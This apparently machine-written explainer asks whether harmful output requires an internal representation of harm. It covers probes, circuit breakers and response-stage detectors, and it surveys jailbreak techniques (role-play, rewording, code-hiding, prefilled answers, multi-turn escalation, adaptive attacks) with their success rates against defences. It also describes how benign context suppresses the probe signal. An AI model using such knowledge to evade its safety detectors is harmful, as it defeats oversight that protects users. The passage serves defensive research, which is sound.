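# Does a language model have to represent harm internally to produce harmful output, and can a detector read it?

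## The argument that harm must show inside the model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer such models to the public also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. It may present the request as role-play, reword it to sound innocent, or hide it in computer code. Developers can train a filter on known disguises, but people keep inventing new ones.

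Some researchers argue that a jailbreak can disguise the request, but the model still has to write the answer, and it cannot write harmful content without representing that content internally. If so, a detector that reads the model's internal state during the answer should catch harmful answers however the request was disguised, even if the disguise was invented after the detector was trained. Part of this necessity argument follows from the design of language models, but the rest depends on claims about what these networks happen to learn, which could turn out to be false.

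### How a model writes, and how to read its internal state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the network computes a vector of numbers at every one of its layers. These vectors are its activations, or hidden states. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum, leaving out some rescaling:

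$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the activation at a token depends only on the text up to and including that token, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out.

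The model uses the top-layer activation at the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. According to *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), the next token can come only from this activation. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

A detector can read a model's activations on the user's input before the model writes anything (the prompt stage), or on the tokens of the answer as the model writes them (the response stage). The necessity argument is about the response stage, so someone who accepts it can grant that a well-disguised harmful request evades a detector at the prompt stage.

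The simplest way to look for a concept in activations is to subtract averages. Take a set of texts $D^+$ that have some property and a set $D^-$ that lack it, run the model on all of them, and record the activation $h(x)$ at a fixed layer and position. The direction for the property is the difference of the two means, rescaled to length one:

$$v = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}, \qquad \bar h^{\pm} = \frac{1}{|D^{\pm}|}\sum_{x \in D^{\pm}} h(x)$$

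The product $h \cdot v$ measures how far a new activation $h$ lies along the direction $v$. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction this way from the last-token activations of 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. For the response stage, they averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and subtracted those for harmless answers from those for harmful ones. A refusal direction comes from the same kind of subtraction, between activations when the model refuses and when it complies. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the two directions are nearly at right angles, so an input can activate one without the other.

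A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. A linear probe for harm has the form

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probe gets its labelled examples as nearly right as it can. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), probes of this form learned from 3,600 examples, one probe per layer, and faced a further 400 as a check. Accuracy ran from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in the later ones.

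Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where one sets the threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with an excellent AUROC can still be impractical if its false-positive rate, the share of harmless examples it flags, is too high. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

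### The argument and its four premises

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, where they defended a training method that disrupts a model's representations of harmful content. They held that the method needs no knowledge of particular attacks, because the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". They also argued that an answer takes many steps to write, so an attacker has to keep control at every step, and each step gives the defender another chance. Finally, they argued that the defender only needs to cover a well-defined set of outputs, which is feasible, unlike listing every input that might lead to harm.

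Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* makes a related argument. It describes patterns in the activations of Claude, Anthropic's language model, that amount to "this seems harmful", and argues that attackers will find these patterns much harder to manipulate than the model's final output. That could be true even if a model can produce harmful output without representing harm internally.

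Spelled out, the necessity argument needs four premises:

1. To write harmful content, the model must compute that content.
2. Computing it involves a representation of the content as harmful, over and above its subject matter.
3. This representation is common to all attacks.
4. A detector trained on some examples of it reads it in others, at a tolerable false-positive rate.

If all four premises are true, a suitable detector will catch harmful answers from attacks it has never encountered. The inference seems sound enough, so the argument depends on whether the premises are true.

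Zou and colleagues restrict the claim to content that a model should never produce and to single-turn conversations. They also tested probes that read every token of the answer, and they note that the attackers in those tests did not know about the probe. An attacker who searches for inputs that defeat the detector poses a separate problem, because the search will find the inputs where premise 4 fails, even if they are rare.

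### Why the first premise is nearly trivial

The tokens a model writes go back in as input, and its activations are a function of that input. The activations could lose the content only if the network mapped different texts to the same activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this practically never happens. For any two different texts, at least one setting of the network's parameters produces different activations. Because activations are a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the parameters, the settings that produce identical activations for those texts must form a set of measure zero. A random initialization falls outside that set with probability one, and gradient descent does not lead into it.

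They backed the proof with billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activation. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations at one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. Someone could break the result on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, but ordinary training does not do that.

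An older argument yields the same conclusion in terms of information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, were concerned with grammar, but their reasoning works for any property. Let $S$ be the text, $h(S)$ its activations, $T$ the property, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells about another. If no two texts share their activations, then

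$$I(T; h(S)) = I(T; S)$$

As with grammar, the activations hold exactly as much information about harm as the exchange does. This is also true of coded answers. Anthropic describes jailbreaks in which the answer uses an innocent word for a dangerous chemical, so that the answer looks harmless when read alone. But the activations at the answer's tokens also depend on the prompt, which contains the key to the code.

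Premise 1 therefore holds, but it gives the argument little support. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues already holds at random initialization, before any training. An untrained network that writes gibberish preserves its input as well as a finished model does, and nobody would say that it represents harm. Besides, a decoder strong enough to rebuild the whole exchange and then judge it would do no more than a filter that reads the exchange as text. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the interesting question is how easily one can extract a property, and admitted that they knew of hardly any attempt to define "easily" precisely.

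### Present, read and used

The word "represents" can mean three different things. Information about harm is present if some decoder, however complex, could compute it from the activations. A particular detector reads that information if the detector's score tracks harm on the texts in question. The model uses the information if removing it would change the model's behavior.

As the last few paragraphs showed, information about harm is trivially present in the model's activations. Whether it can be read depends on the detector, and a more flexible probe may succeed where a linear one fails. But Barez and colleagues warn that a complex probe may compute the property itself. In that case, its success shows that the property is "computable from" the activations, but not whether it is "encoded in" them.

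A successful probe shows that a model's activations correlate with a property, but not whether the model relies on that property. This is the main criticism in *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method. Later experiments found that the information a probe can read and the information that affects a model's output can differ. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects, but swapping those activations between images did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, although probes found little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features a probe relies on have little effect on the model's output, while a smaller set matters to both.

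To test for use, one has to intervene. A common procedure deletes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights $w$ and then watches what the model does:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If deleting part of a network changes its behaviour, that part probably contributed to the behaviour, though the deletion may also have damaged something else. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the network may have a second copy of the deleted part elsewhere.

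A further question about harm is what the model uses the information for, which might include deciding whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied this by swapping increasingly large slices of the moral representation in OLMo-3, an open model, between 42 matched pairs of requests. As the slices grew, the model's moral judgements responded to more of the swapped content, while refusal levelled off at the effect of a single harm direction. In a Llama model, refusal drew on moral content more broadly.

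The necessity argument, however, requires that a model depend on its representation of harm to write harmful content. If a model could write the same answer equally well without that representation, a detector might still find harm in every jailbreak anyone has tried, but only because the signal happens to accompany the content. An attacker who found a way to suppress the signal could then evade the detector and still get an equally good answer. A reliable correlation may be good enough for everyday monitoring, but it doesn't show that the representation is necessary.

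### Why the other three premises are empirical

A model needs to represent the chemistry to write out the steps for making a poison. Premise 2 depends on whether it must also represent the chemistry as harmful, and the mechanics of transformers don't settle that. Training on next-token prediction favours whatever helps to predict the next token. Moral distinctions may well help, and there is evidence that models learn them early. Reblitz-Richardson could read moral content with a linear probe at 100% accuracy in all 25 states of OLMo-3 examined, starting long before any safety training. But a model can form a representation without needing it for its task. Belinkov cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property made no difference to the task, and probes could still learn to predict the property.

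A probe for harm may also be detecting something else. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a parallel from grammar, where a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories may instead be identifying individual words, since most words belong to one category. Collections of harmful requests are full of explosives and malware, while collections of harmless ones are mostly about everyday things, so a probe can tell the two apart by topic without detecting harm. A difference of means taken over such collections may likewise reflect topic rather than harm.

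Premise 3 cannot be literally true. Suppose two different jailbreaks produce the same answer, word for word. The text before the answer differs, so by the theorem that made premise 1 trivial, the activations differ at every token of the answer. The attacks can have at most some component of the activation in common, such as its position along a harmfulness direction, and finding out whether they do requires examining the activations.

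Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state could in principle misrepresent the property. On this account, a model that represents harm could also get it wrong. Some jailbreaks may work by making the model represent harmful content as harmless throughout its answer. The necessity argument needs evidence or reasoning beyond the definition of representation to rule this out.

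The early evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that several kinds of successful attack suppressed certain components in the early layers of two Llama models, while components in the middle layers still responded strongly. This is encouraging for the argument, but they took their readings at the end of the prompt and along a refusal direction. Their sample was also small. Of roughly 10,000 attack attempts, only 378 on one model and 176 on the other turned a refusal into a success. Chua and colleagues compared a role-play attack, a rewording attack and one that hides the request in code. Each left a different pattern at the prompt stage. During the answer, the role-play and rewording attacks produced patterns like those of ordinary harmful answers, while the code attack produced a weaker signal in a separate region.

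As for premise 4, a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may include marks of the particular attacks that produced them. It also depends on the kinds of harm in the training set. When Zou and colleagues trained their method on one category of harm and tested it on others, protection depended largely on how similar the categories were. Even at its best, then, the argument gives reason to expect a probe to transfer to new disguises, but not to new kinds of harm. The detector must also avoid flagging chemistry students and security engineers, whose conversations resemble harmful ones more than most do.

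### What would count against each premise

Given premise 1, a strong enough decoder will always succeed, so tests of the other premises must use simple detectors, such as linear probes.

| Premise | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. The model computes the content it writes | Different exchanges that leave identical activations in a normally trained model |
| 2. It represents the content as harmful, beyond its subject matter | An AUROC that drops to about 0.5 once the harmful and harmless texts share a subject; or a model that writes harmful answers just as well after researchers remove its representation of harm |
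| 3. The representation is common to all attacks | Separate detectors that each work on their own type of attack, where no single detector works on all of them |
| 4. A detector trained on some examples reads it in others | A detector that misses unfamiliar attacks, or catches them only by flagging many harmless texts, where one trained on all the attacks does well |

Barez and colleagues say it is a misuse of probing to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a property is not encoded, since another probe might find it. A single failed detector is therefore weak evidence against premise 2 or 3, though it may be good evidence against premise 4.

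A model may represent the harm in its own answer, in a form that a probe can easily read, and still finish the answer. This would not count against any of the four, though it may appear to. It would be a failure of the model's safety training, whereas the necessity argument is about what a detector can find, and a detector would be useful in exactly this case.

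## Circuit breakers: blocking harmful output by rerouting representations

If a model cannot write a harmful answer without a particular internal representation, then destroying that representation should stop every attack. Zou and colleagues developed circuit breakers as a defence, but the method also comes close to testing this prediction. It retrains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its original activations. Under attack, the retrained model often starts a harmful answer and then produces gibberish.

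As with the deletion experiments described earlier, whether attacks succeed after this training would not by itself show whether a model must represent harm to produce harmful output. Some attacks may still work because the training failed to destroy the representation in those cases. If every attack fails, the training may have broken something else the model needed to produce the answers. Interpreting either result therefore requires knowing what the training changes.

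### How rerouting works

The main version of the method, representation rerouting, needs two sets of text. Zou and colleagues built the circuit-breaker set by having an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removing any examples worded too much like their test benchmark. The retain set contains text on which the model's behavior should stay the same, including ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful.

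The first set is harder to build for a model that already refuses harmful requests. If the model reads a harmful request before the harmful answer, its activations may reflect its tendency to refuse, and the training would then disrupt refusal instead of harmful output. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept the answers. With no request to refuse, the model should process the answer roughly as it would after a successful jailbreak. On Llama-3-8B, adding these answers without requests to the first set cut average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%. Zou and colleagues also put examples of proper refusals in the retain set. Without those examples, attack success fell further, to 0.6%, but the model's general performance suffered.

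Training uses two copies of the model, a frozen original and a copy with small trainable adapters, and both copies read the same text. Let $h_s$ be an activation of the original on text from the circuit-breaker set, and $h'_s$ the activation of the new copy at the same token and layer. The rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_s, h'_s)\big), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

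The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so moving the new activation more than 90 degrees from the original doesn't reduce the loss any further.

On text from the retain set, the retain loss is the distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h_r - h'_r \rVert_2$$

The total loss weighs the two against each other, and the weights change during training:

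$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \mathcal{L}_s + c_r \mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \quad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ the total number of steps and $\alpha$ a constant. At first nearly all the weight is on rerouting, and by the last step the two weights are equal. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and trained for 150 steps, so $c_s$ fell from about 10 to 5 while $c_r$ rose from about 0 to 5. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

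### The loss on two small vectors

An activation in Llama-3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show what the rerouting loss does. Suppose that the first number is the activation's position along a harmfulness direction, and that the second stands for everything else, such as subject and grammar. On some harmful text the original model has the activation $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. The new copy might end up with any of the following:

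| New activation $h'$ | Cosine with $(3, 4)$ | Rerouting loss | Harm component |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 4)$, unchanged | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $(0, 4)$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $(4, -3)$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $(-3, -4)$ | −1 | 0 | −3 |

In the second row, the harm component is gone, but the loss is still 0.8 because the rest of the activation has not changed. In the third row, the loss is zero even though the harm component has grown from 3 to 4. The formula pushes the whole activation away from its old direction, including whatever the activation encodes about subject and grammar, and contains nothing specific to harm.

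Suppose that halfway through training, at step 75, the harmful activation has reached $(0, 4)$ and a harmless one has drifted from $(0, 5)$ to $(0.3, 4.6)$, a distance of 0.5. With $\alpha = 10$, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and the total loss is $7.5 \times 0.8 + 2.5 \times 0.5 = 7.25$. Further training will reduce this loss mostly by changing the harmful activation's direction.

The constraint is even looser for vectors of 4,096 numbers. Two random vectors of that size are almost always close to perpendicular, so nearly any unrelated activation will satisfy the rerouting loss. The loss can therefore be connected to harm only through the choice of texts.

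### What the method achieved in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours. They tried the plain requests and nine attacks that the training had not included. The table gives attack success rates for the most relevant settings.

| Setting | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
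|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Rewording by another model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimised string of tokens | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised input vectors (embedding attack) | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Direct change to activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
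| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The results for prefilled answers fit the necessity argument. A prefilled answer bypasses the decision to refuse, but the model still has to write the rest, and with circuit breakers it almost never managed to. The embedding attack replaces words with directly optimised vectors, which an ordinary chatbot user could not do, and it still failed about nine times in ten on Llama-3-8B. When Zou and colleagues forced a Llama model to begin its reply with a tool call, circuit breakers reduced harmful compliance from 82% to 14%. For a model that reads images, they reduced the success rate of attacks using optimised images from 91.0% to 14.3%.

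The training reduced harmful output with little loss of general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama from 8.05 to 8.00. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama. The refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real users did rise, from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama.

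Circuit breakers also compare well with adversarial training, which trains a model against known attacks. A Mistral model trained against the optimised token string let that attack through only 7.8% of the time, less often than circuit breakers did. But a related attack that searches for effective rewordings still succeeded 68.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for circuit breakers, and the adversarially trained model's MT-Bench score dropped to 6.00. Circuit breakers are trained on harmful answers, and this carried over to new attacks much better than training on one attack.

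### A detector inside the model

The adapters in a model with circuit breakers process all text. To move the activations only on harmful text, they must distinguish it from harmless text. So the training in effect builds a detector into the model, and an attack can succeed because this detector misses the harm, even if the model still represents it. That would be a failure of premise 4, that a detector trained on some examples detects harm in others.

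Zou and colleagues' experiment with separate categories of harm showed that the detector also depends on which kinds of harm are in the training set. On Llama, training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. If all harmful answers shared one representation of harm, and the training had found it, the choice of category should have mattered little. It mattered less on Mistral, so the result may depend on the model. Llama may also have a shared representation, with training on a narrow category having learned to detect the subject matter instead of the harm.

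Zou and colleagues also tested when the circuit breakers take effect. They gave Llama-3-8B, with and without circuit breakers, a prefilled opening to drug-making instructions and compared the two versions' activations token by token. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between them changed sharply while the models were still processing the prefilled words. Mistral showed the same pattern on this example, but when the researchers disguised the drug's name, its activations changed mainly after it began generating text.

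In the undisguised example, the circuit breakers reacted to a prefilled opening that names the subject of the answer but contains none of the instructions. That is weak evidence about whether the model needs a representation of harm to write the harmful content itself. The rerouting loss also covered the user text that remained in the circuit-breaker set, so the model may have learned to react to requests as well as answers. The disguised example fits the necessity argument better, because the circuit breakers reacted once the model was writing. Attack success rates don't distinguish answers that break down because of their first words from answers that break down when the harmful details appear.

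### Later tests with single messages

*TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares circuit breakers with newer defences, using optimised attacks, fixed templates and prefilled answers. Circuit breakers stopped 97.4% of these attacks on Llama-3-8B and 90.6% on Mistral-7B, compared with 63.2% and 6.6% for the original models, so the 2024 results hold up for attacks of this kind. Shi and colleagues' own method stopped 99.6% and 98.8%. They argue that harmful content travels along paths spread across many layers, so a defence aimed at isolated components leaves other routes open. If they are right, an attack that still works after two layers are disrupted would not necessarily show that a model can produce harmful output without representing harm.

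Circuit breakers were less reliable on other models and attacks. Chua and colleagues tested them with four attacks, including rewording, nested fiction and code. On Llama-3.1-8B, circuit breakers reduced average attack success from 43.0% to 12.0%, with almost no effect on capability. On Qwen-2.5-7B, they reduced it only from 63.2% to 50.9%, and the nested-fiction attack worked as well as before. HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues propose, reduced average attack success to 9.2% and 13.3% on the same two models.

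In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also applied circuit breaking to a Qwen2.5-7B model, with different training data and attacks, and reduced the success rate of one attack from 76.0% to 15.5%. The weak result in the other comparison may therefore have more to do with the training set or the settings than with how Qwen represents harm.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack that hides the request in code held up best, with its success rate falling from 35.0% to 27.7%. Chua and colleagues found that this type of attack also left a weaker and separate harmfulness signal during the answer. That may explain why it held up, since circuit breakers trained on plain harmful answers would have less to react to. But they measured the original model, so their results don't show what happened inside the retrained one.

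### Conversations with several turns

Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations, and in later tests multi-turn attacks succeeded more than half the time despite circuit breakers. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues tested the released Llama-3-8B model with circuit breakers against an attack that approaches its goal gradually over several messages. In 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful goals, the attack succeeded 54.2% of the time with circuit breakers and 64.2% of the time on the original model. In *NEXUS* (2025), another multi-turn attack succeeded 55.2% of the time against circuit breakers and 79.0% without a defence.

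Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined five successful conversations they had carried out by hand. They fed the final harmful answer back into the model word for word, but varied the text before it. The answer's tokens were always the same, so any difference in their activations had to come from the context. To read the activations, they trained probes, in this case small neural networks, on harmful and harmless answers from Zou and colleagues' two training sets. The probes were 99.7% accurate on the original model and 99.9% accurate on the one with circuit breakers. These figures probably overstate the probes' accuracy, because they split the data randomly by token, so tokens from a single answer could appear in both training and test data.

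The probes flagged many of the answer's tokens as harmful when it followed a direct harmful request, but far fewer when it followed the full conversation. Adding a single earlier exchange before the final one was usually enough to reduce the share sharply. The effect depended on the content of the earlier text, including in some cases the model's own replies, and it was almost the same whether the conversation appeared as separate turns or as one long user message.

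Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the innocuous context keeps the model in a "benign" region, where it represents even the final answer as harmless. If so, premise 3 is doubtful, because the same harmful words would lack the shared representation once the context changes. A weaker reading is that probes trained on single exchanges did not generalize to long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether their probes capture the model's notion of harm or some other difference between the two kinds of text. Five conversations are also a small sample. On either reading, a detector trained on single exchanges failed on longer conversations, which counts against premise 4.

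Lu and colleagues give a reason to prefer the weaker reading. They added harmful queries and answers from multi-turn dialogues to the circuit-breaker set and retrained Llama-3-8B. The success rate of the gradual attack fell from 34% to 10%, that of a second multi-turn attack from 58.5% to 16.5%, and that of a third from 25% to 0.5%. The training dialogues came from the same earlier paper as the second attack, which may have contributed to that drop, but the other two attacks came from elsewhere. So harmful answers in long conversations do produce something in the activations that rerouting can act on, if the training includes suitable examples.

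However, the signal it relied on was not very specific to harm. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.8% to 23.6% on XSTest, and from 13.7% to 52.0% on another collection, PHTest. When Lu and colleagues plotted the activations, harmless texts on sensitive subjects were mixed in with harmful ones. For instance, a question about what a drug does to the body could be grouped with the harmful texts.

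Their own method, X-Boundary, adds a loss that pushes such borderline cases apart from harmful ones. It matched the retrained circuit breakers on two of the three attacks and came within half a percentage point on the third, while refusing only 8.4% of XSTest and 28.7% of PHTest. Training can therefore separate harmful text from similar harmless text more cleanly, but this does not show that the original model already separated them, because the extra loss reshapes the activations.

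### What the surviving attacks use

When an attack gets past circuit breakers, the model may be writing harmful content from a different representation, or from the usual one, which the training disrupted too weakly. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, offer some evidence on this. They took 159 harmful requests with their answers and made variants by changing capital letters at random and by translating the text into five languages. The meaning stayed the same, so a shared representation of harm ought to survive. They then measured how far training had moved the activations on each text, and divided the movement for the variant by the movement for the plain version:

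$$\text{ratio} = \frac{d(h'_{\text{variant}},\, h_{\text{variant}})}{d(h'_{\text{plain}},\, h_{\text{plain}})}$$

For each request, Simko and colleagues kept the smallest ratio among the variants, then averaged over requests and layers. A value of 1 would mean that training disrupts even the least affected variant as much as the original text. Circuit breakers scored 0.63 by straight-line distance and 0.49 by change in direction, so on average the activations for the least affected variant moved about half to two thirds as much as those for the original text.

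Training seems to have disrupted this representation too weakly rather than missed it entirely, since an untouched representation would score close to 0. But the score is indirect evidence. It measures how far whole activations move, and an activation can move a long way and keep its harm component, as the small vectors above showed. The score is also the smallest of several ratios, so it can be low even when most variants do well.

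Simko and colleagues attribute the weakness to the loss, which requires new harmful activations to differ from the old ones but not from the activations of harmless text, and does not require them to resemble one another. The activations for a harmful text can therefore take many values, including some that still let the model write a useful answer. Their own method, a form of contrastive training, adds both requirements and raised the score to 0.80 by distance and 0.66 by direction. A version that also trained on deliberately difficult harmful activations reached 0.80 and 0.70.

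The attack success rate also depends on how success is measured. Simko and colleagues repeated the embedding attack on Llama-3-8B with six configurations for each of 41 harmful requests and kept the worst result. The attack succeeded against circuit breakers on 90.2% of the requests according to the HarmBench classifier, but on 29.3% according to StrongREJECT, which scores harmfulness on a finer scale. The HarmBench classifier often labeled an answer based on its opening, even when the rest was nonsense. The stricter figure matters more for the necessity argument, because a promising first sentence followed by gibberish doesn't count as harmful output. But 29.3% is about three times the 9.6% that Zou and colleagues reported for an embedding attack. The six tries per request may explain some of the gap.

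Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapt to the defence can reach 100% success against circuit breakers on HarmBench. The prediction that destroying the representation stops every attack has therefore failed for circuit breakers as built. The argument that harmful output requires this representation can still hold only if the training left the representation intact in those cases. That is plausible, given the evidence of weak disruption, but attack success rates cannot establish it. One would have to check whether the old harm component was still present in the retrained model during successful attacks.

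### What blocking an answer proves

Even when circuit breaking succeeds, it may block harmful text without involving any representation of harm. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and applied circuit breaking to some of them, using biology papers as the circuit-breaker set. The papers came from a dataset that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for knowledge related to biological weapons. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions and supplied a passage that contained the answer. Most people could have answered from the passage, but the models with circuit breakers did badly, even though their general abilities were largely unaffected.

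The training blocked a subject, and it could do so without the models representing the papers as harmful. If the circuit-breaker set had contained papers on medieval law, the training would presumably have blocked medieval law. The original circuit breakers may also block subjects rather than harm, since their harmful texts are mostly about subjects that rarely come up in ordinary conversation. Zou and colleagues did include XSTest in the retain set, which puts some pressure on the model to distinguish harm from subjects that only sound harmful. But the extra refusals that Lu and colleagues found suggest that this distinction remained rough.

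The blocked knowledge was also still in the models. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the biology papers, the effect of the circuit breakers quickly wore off. That text could hardly have taught the models specialised virology, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights, and the circuit breakers had only prevented the models from using it. Models that had never seen such papers did not gain the knowledge from this kind of training but, unlike the models with circuit breakers, they could use it when a passage supplied it.

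Rerouting also doesn't remove the information that a text is harmful. The probes of Bullwinkel and colleagues could still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones almost perfectly at layer 20 of the retrained model, although O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim of rerouting as erasing all linearly encoded information about the harmful examples. In a two-dimensional plot, the two groups were much further apart than in the original model. This is consistent with the loss, which moves harmful activations somewhere new and leaves harmless ones in place. Zou and colleagues propose using a probe to detect when circuit breakers have tripped. The retrained model usually fails to write the harmful answer, even though harmful text is easier to identify from its activations than before.

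So the experiment damages the model's whole state on texts from a harmful collection and tests whether the damage spreads to similar texts. It does not remove a representation of harm and show that the model can then no longer write harmful content. Where the activations are rerouted to also seems to matter fairly little. Zou and colleagues trained Mistral with losses that push the activations towards random vectors. Attack success, averaged over six settings, was 6.1% with one of these losses and 2.8% with another, compared with 7.0% for the standard loss, though the random versions reduced general performance more. On Llama, the standard loss worked better, and some random versions failed to train.

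Still, harmful answers under many disguises resemble plain harmful answers closely enough for a single short training run to disrupt most of them. This supports premises 3 and 4 for single-turn attacks, whether or not the shared feature is harm. To test whether harmful output depends on the harm component, an experiment would have to remove that component, leave the subject matter intact, and check that the model still gives good harmless answers on the same subject but fails to give harmful ones. Pruning experiments come closer to this, because they test separately whether a model can produce harmful content and whether it can recognise it.

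## Probes that read the answer as it is written

Circuit breakers change the model, which makes it hard to tell what an attack that still works is exploiting. A probe at the response stage doesn't change the model and only reads activations the model already computes as it writes. Researchers can therefore test the necessity argument directly by training a probe only on plain harmful answers and checking whether it also catches the answers that jailbreaks produce. Zou and colleagues tried this in 2024, in the same paper as circuit breakers, and several groups built more elaborate detectors in 2026.

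### From token scores to an alarm

The probe gives every token of the answer a score, for example $s_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$, where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The detector then has to turn a growing list of scores into a decision. The simplest rule stops the answer as soon as any score crosses a threshold. Other rules average the scores, wait for several high scores in a row, or keep a moving average that favours recent tokens:

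$$m_t = \lambda s_t + (1-\lambda)\, m_{t-1}$$

Suppose a harmless answer contains one alarming word, and its tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. A second answer turns harmful at its fourth token, and its tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7.

| Rule | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mean of all scores | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Peak of the moving average, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.31 | 0.48 |
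| Three scores in a row above 0.5 | No alarm | Alarm at the sixth token |

Judged by the highest score, the harmless answer wrongly appears more harmful. The other rules rank the two correctly, but waiting for three high scores delays the alarm until the harmful part is three tokens long, and the mean falls as harmless tokens are added. With another 94 harmless tokens in front, the harmful answer's mean drops to 0.12, while its highest score is still 0.70.

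The highest-score rule is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long answer, because every token is another chance for one. If each harmless token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others, a harmless answer of 500 tokens would set it off about 5% of the time. Neighbouring scores are not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a threshold that rarely flags a single harmless token can still flag too many harmless answers.

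Training has a difficulty of its own, which is that most datasets label only the answer as a whole. A harmful answer may open with a harmless introduction, and if every token in it counts as harmful, the probe learns to flag introductions. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes probes for 29 open models that handle this by giving each token its own weight in the training loss:

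$$a_t = \frac{\exp(\beta s_t / T)}{\sum_u \exp(\beta s_u / T)}$$

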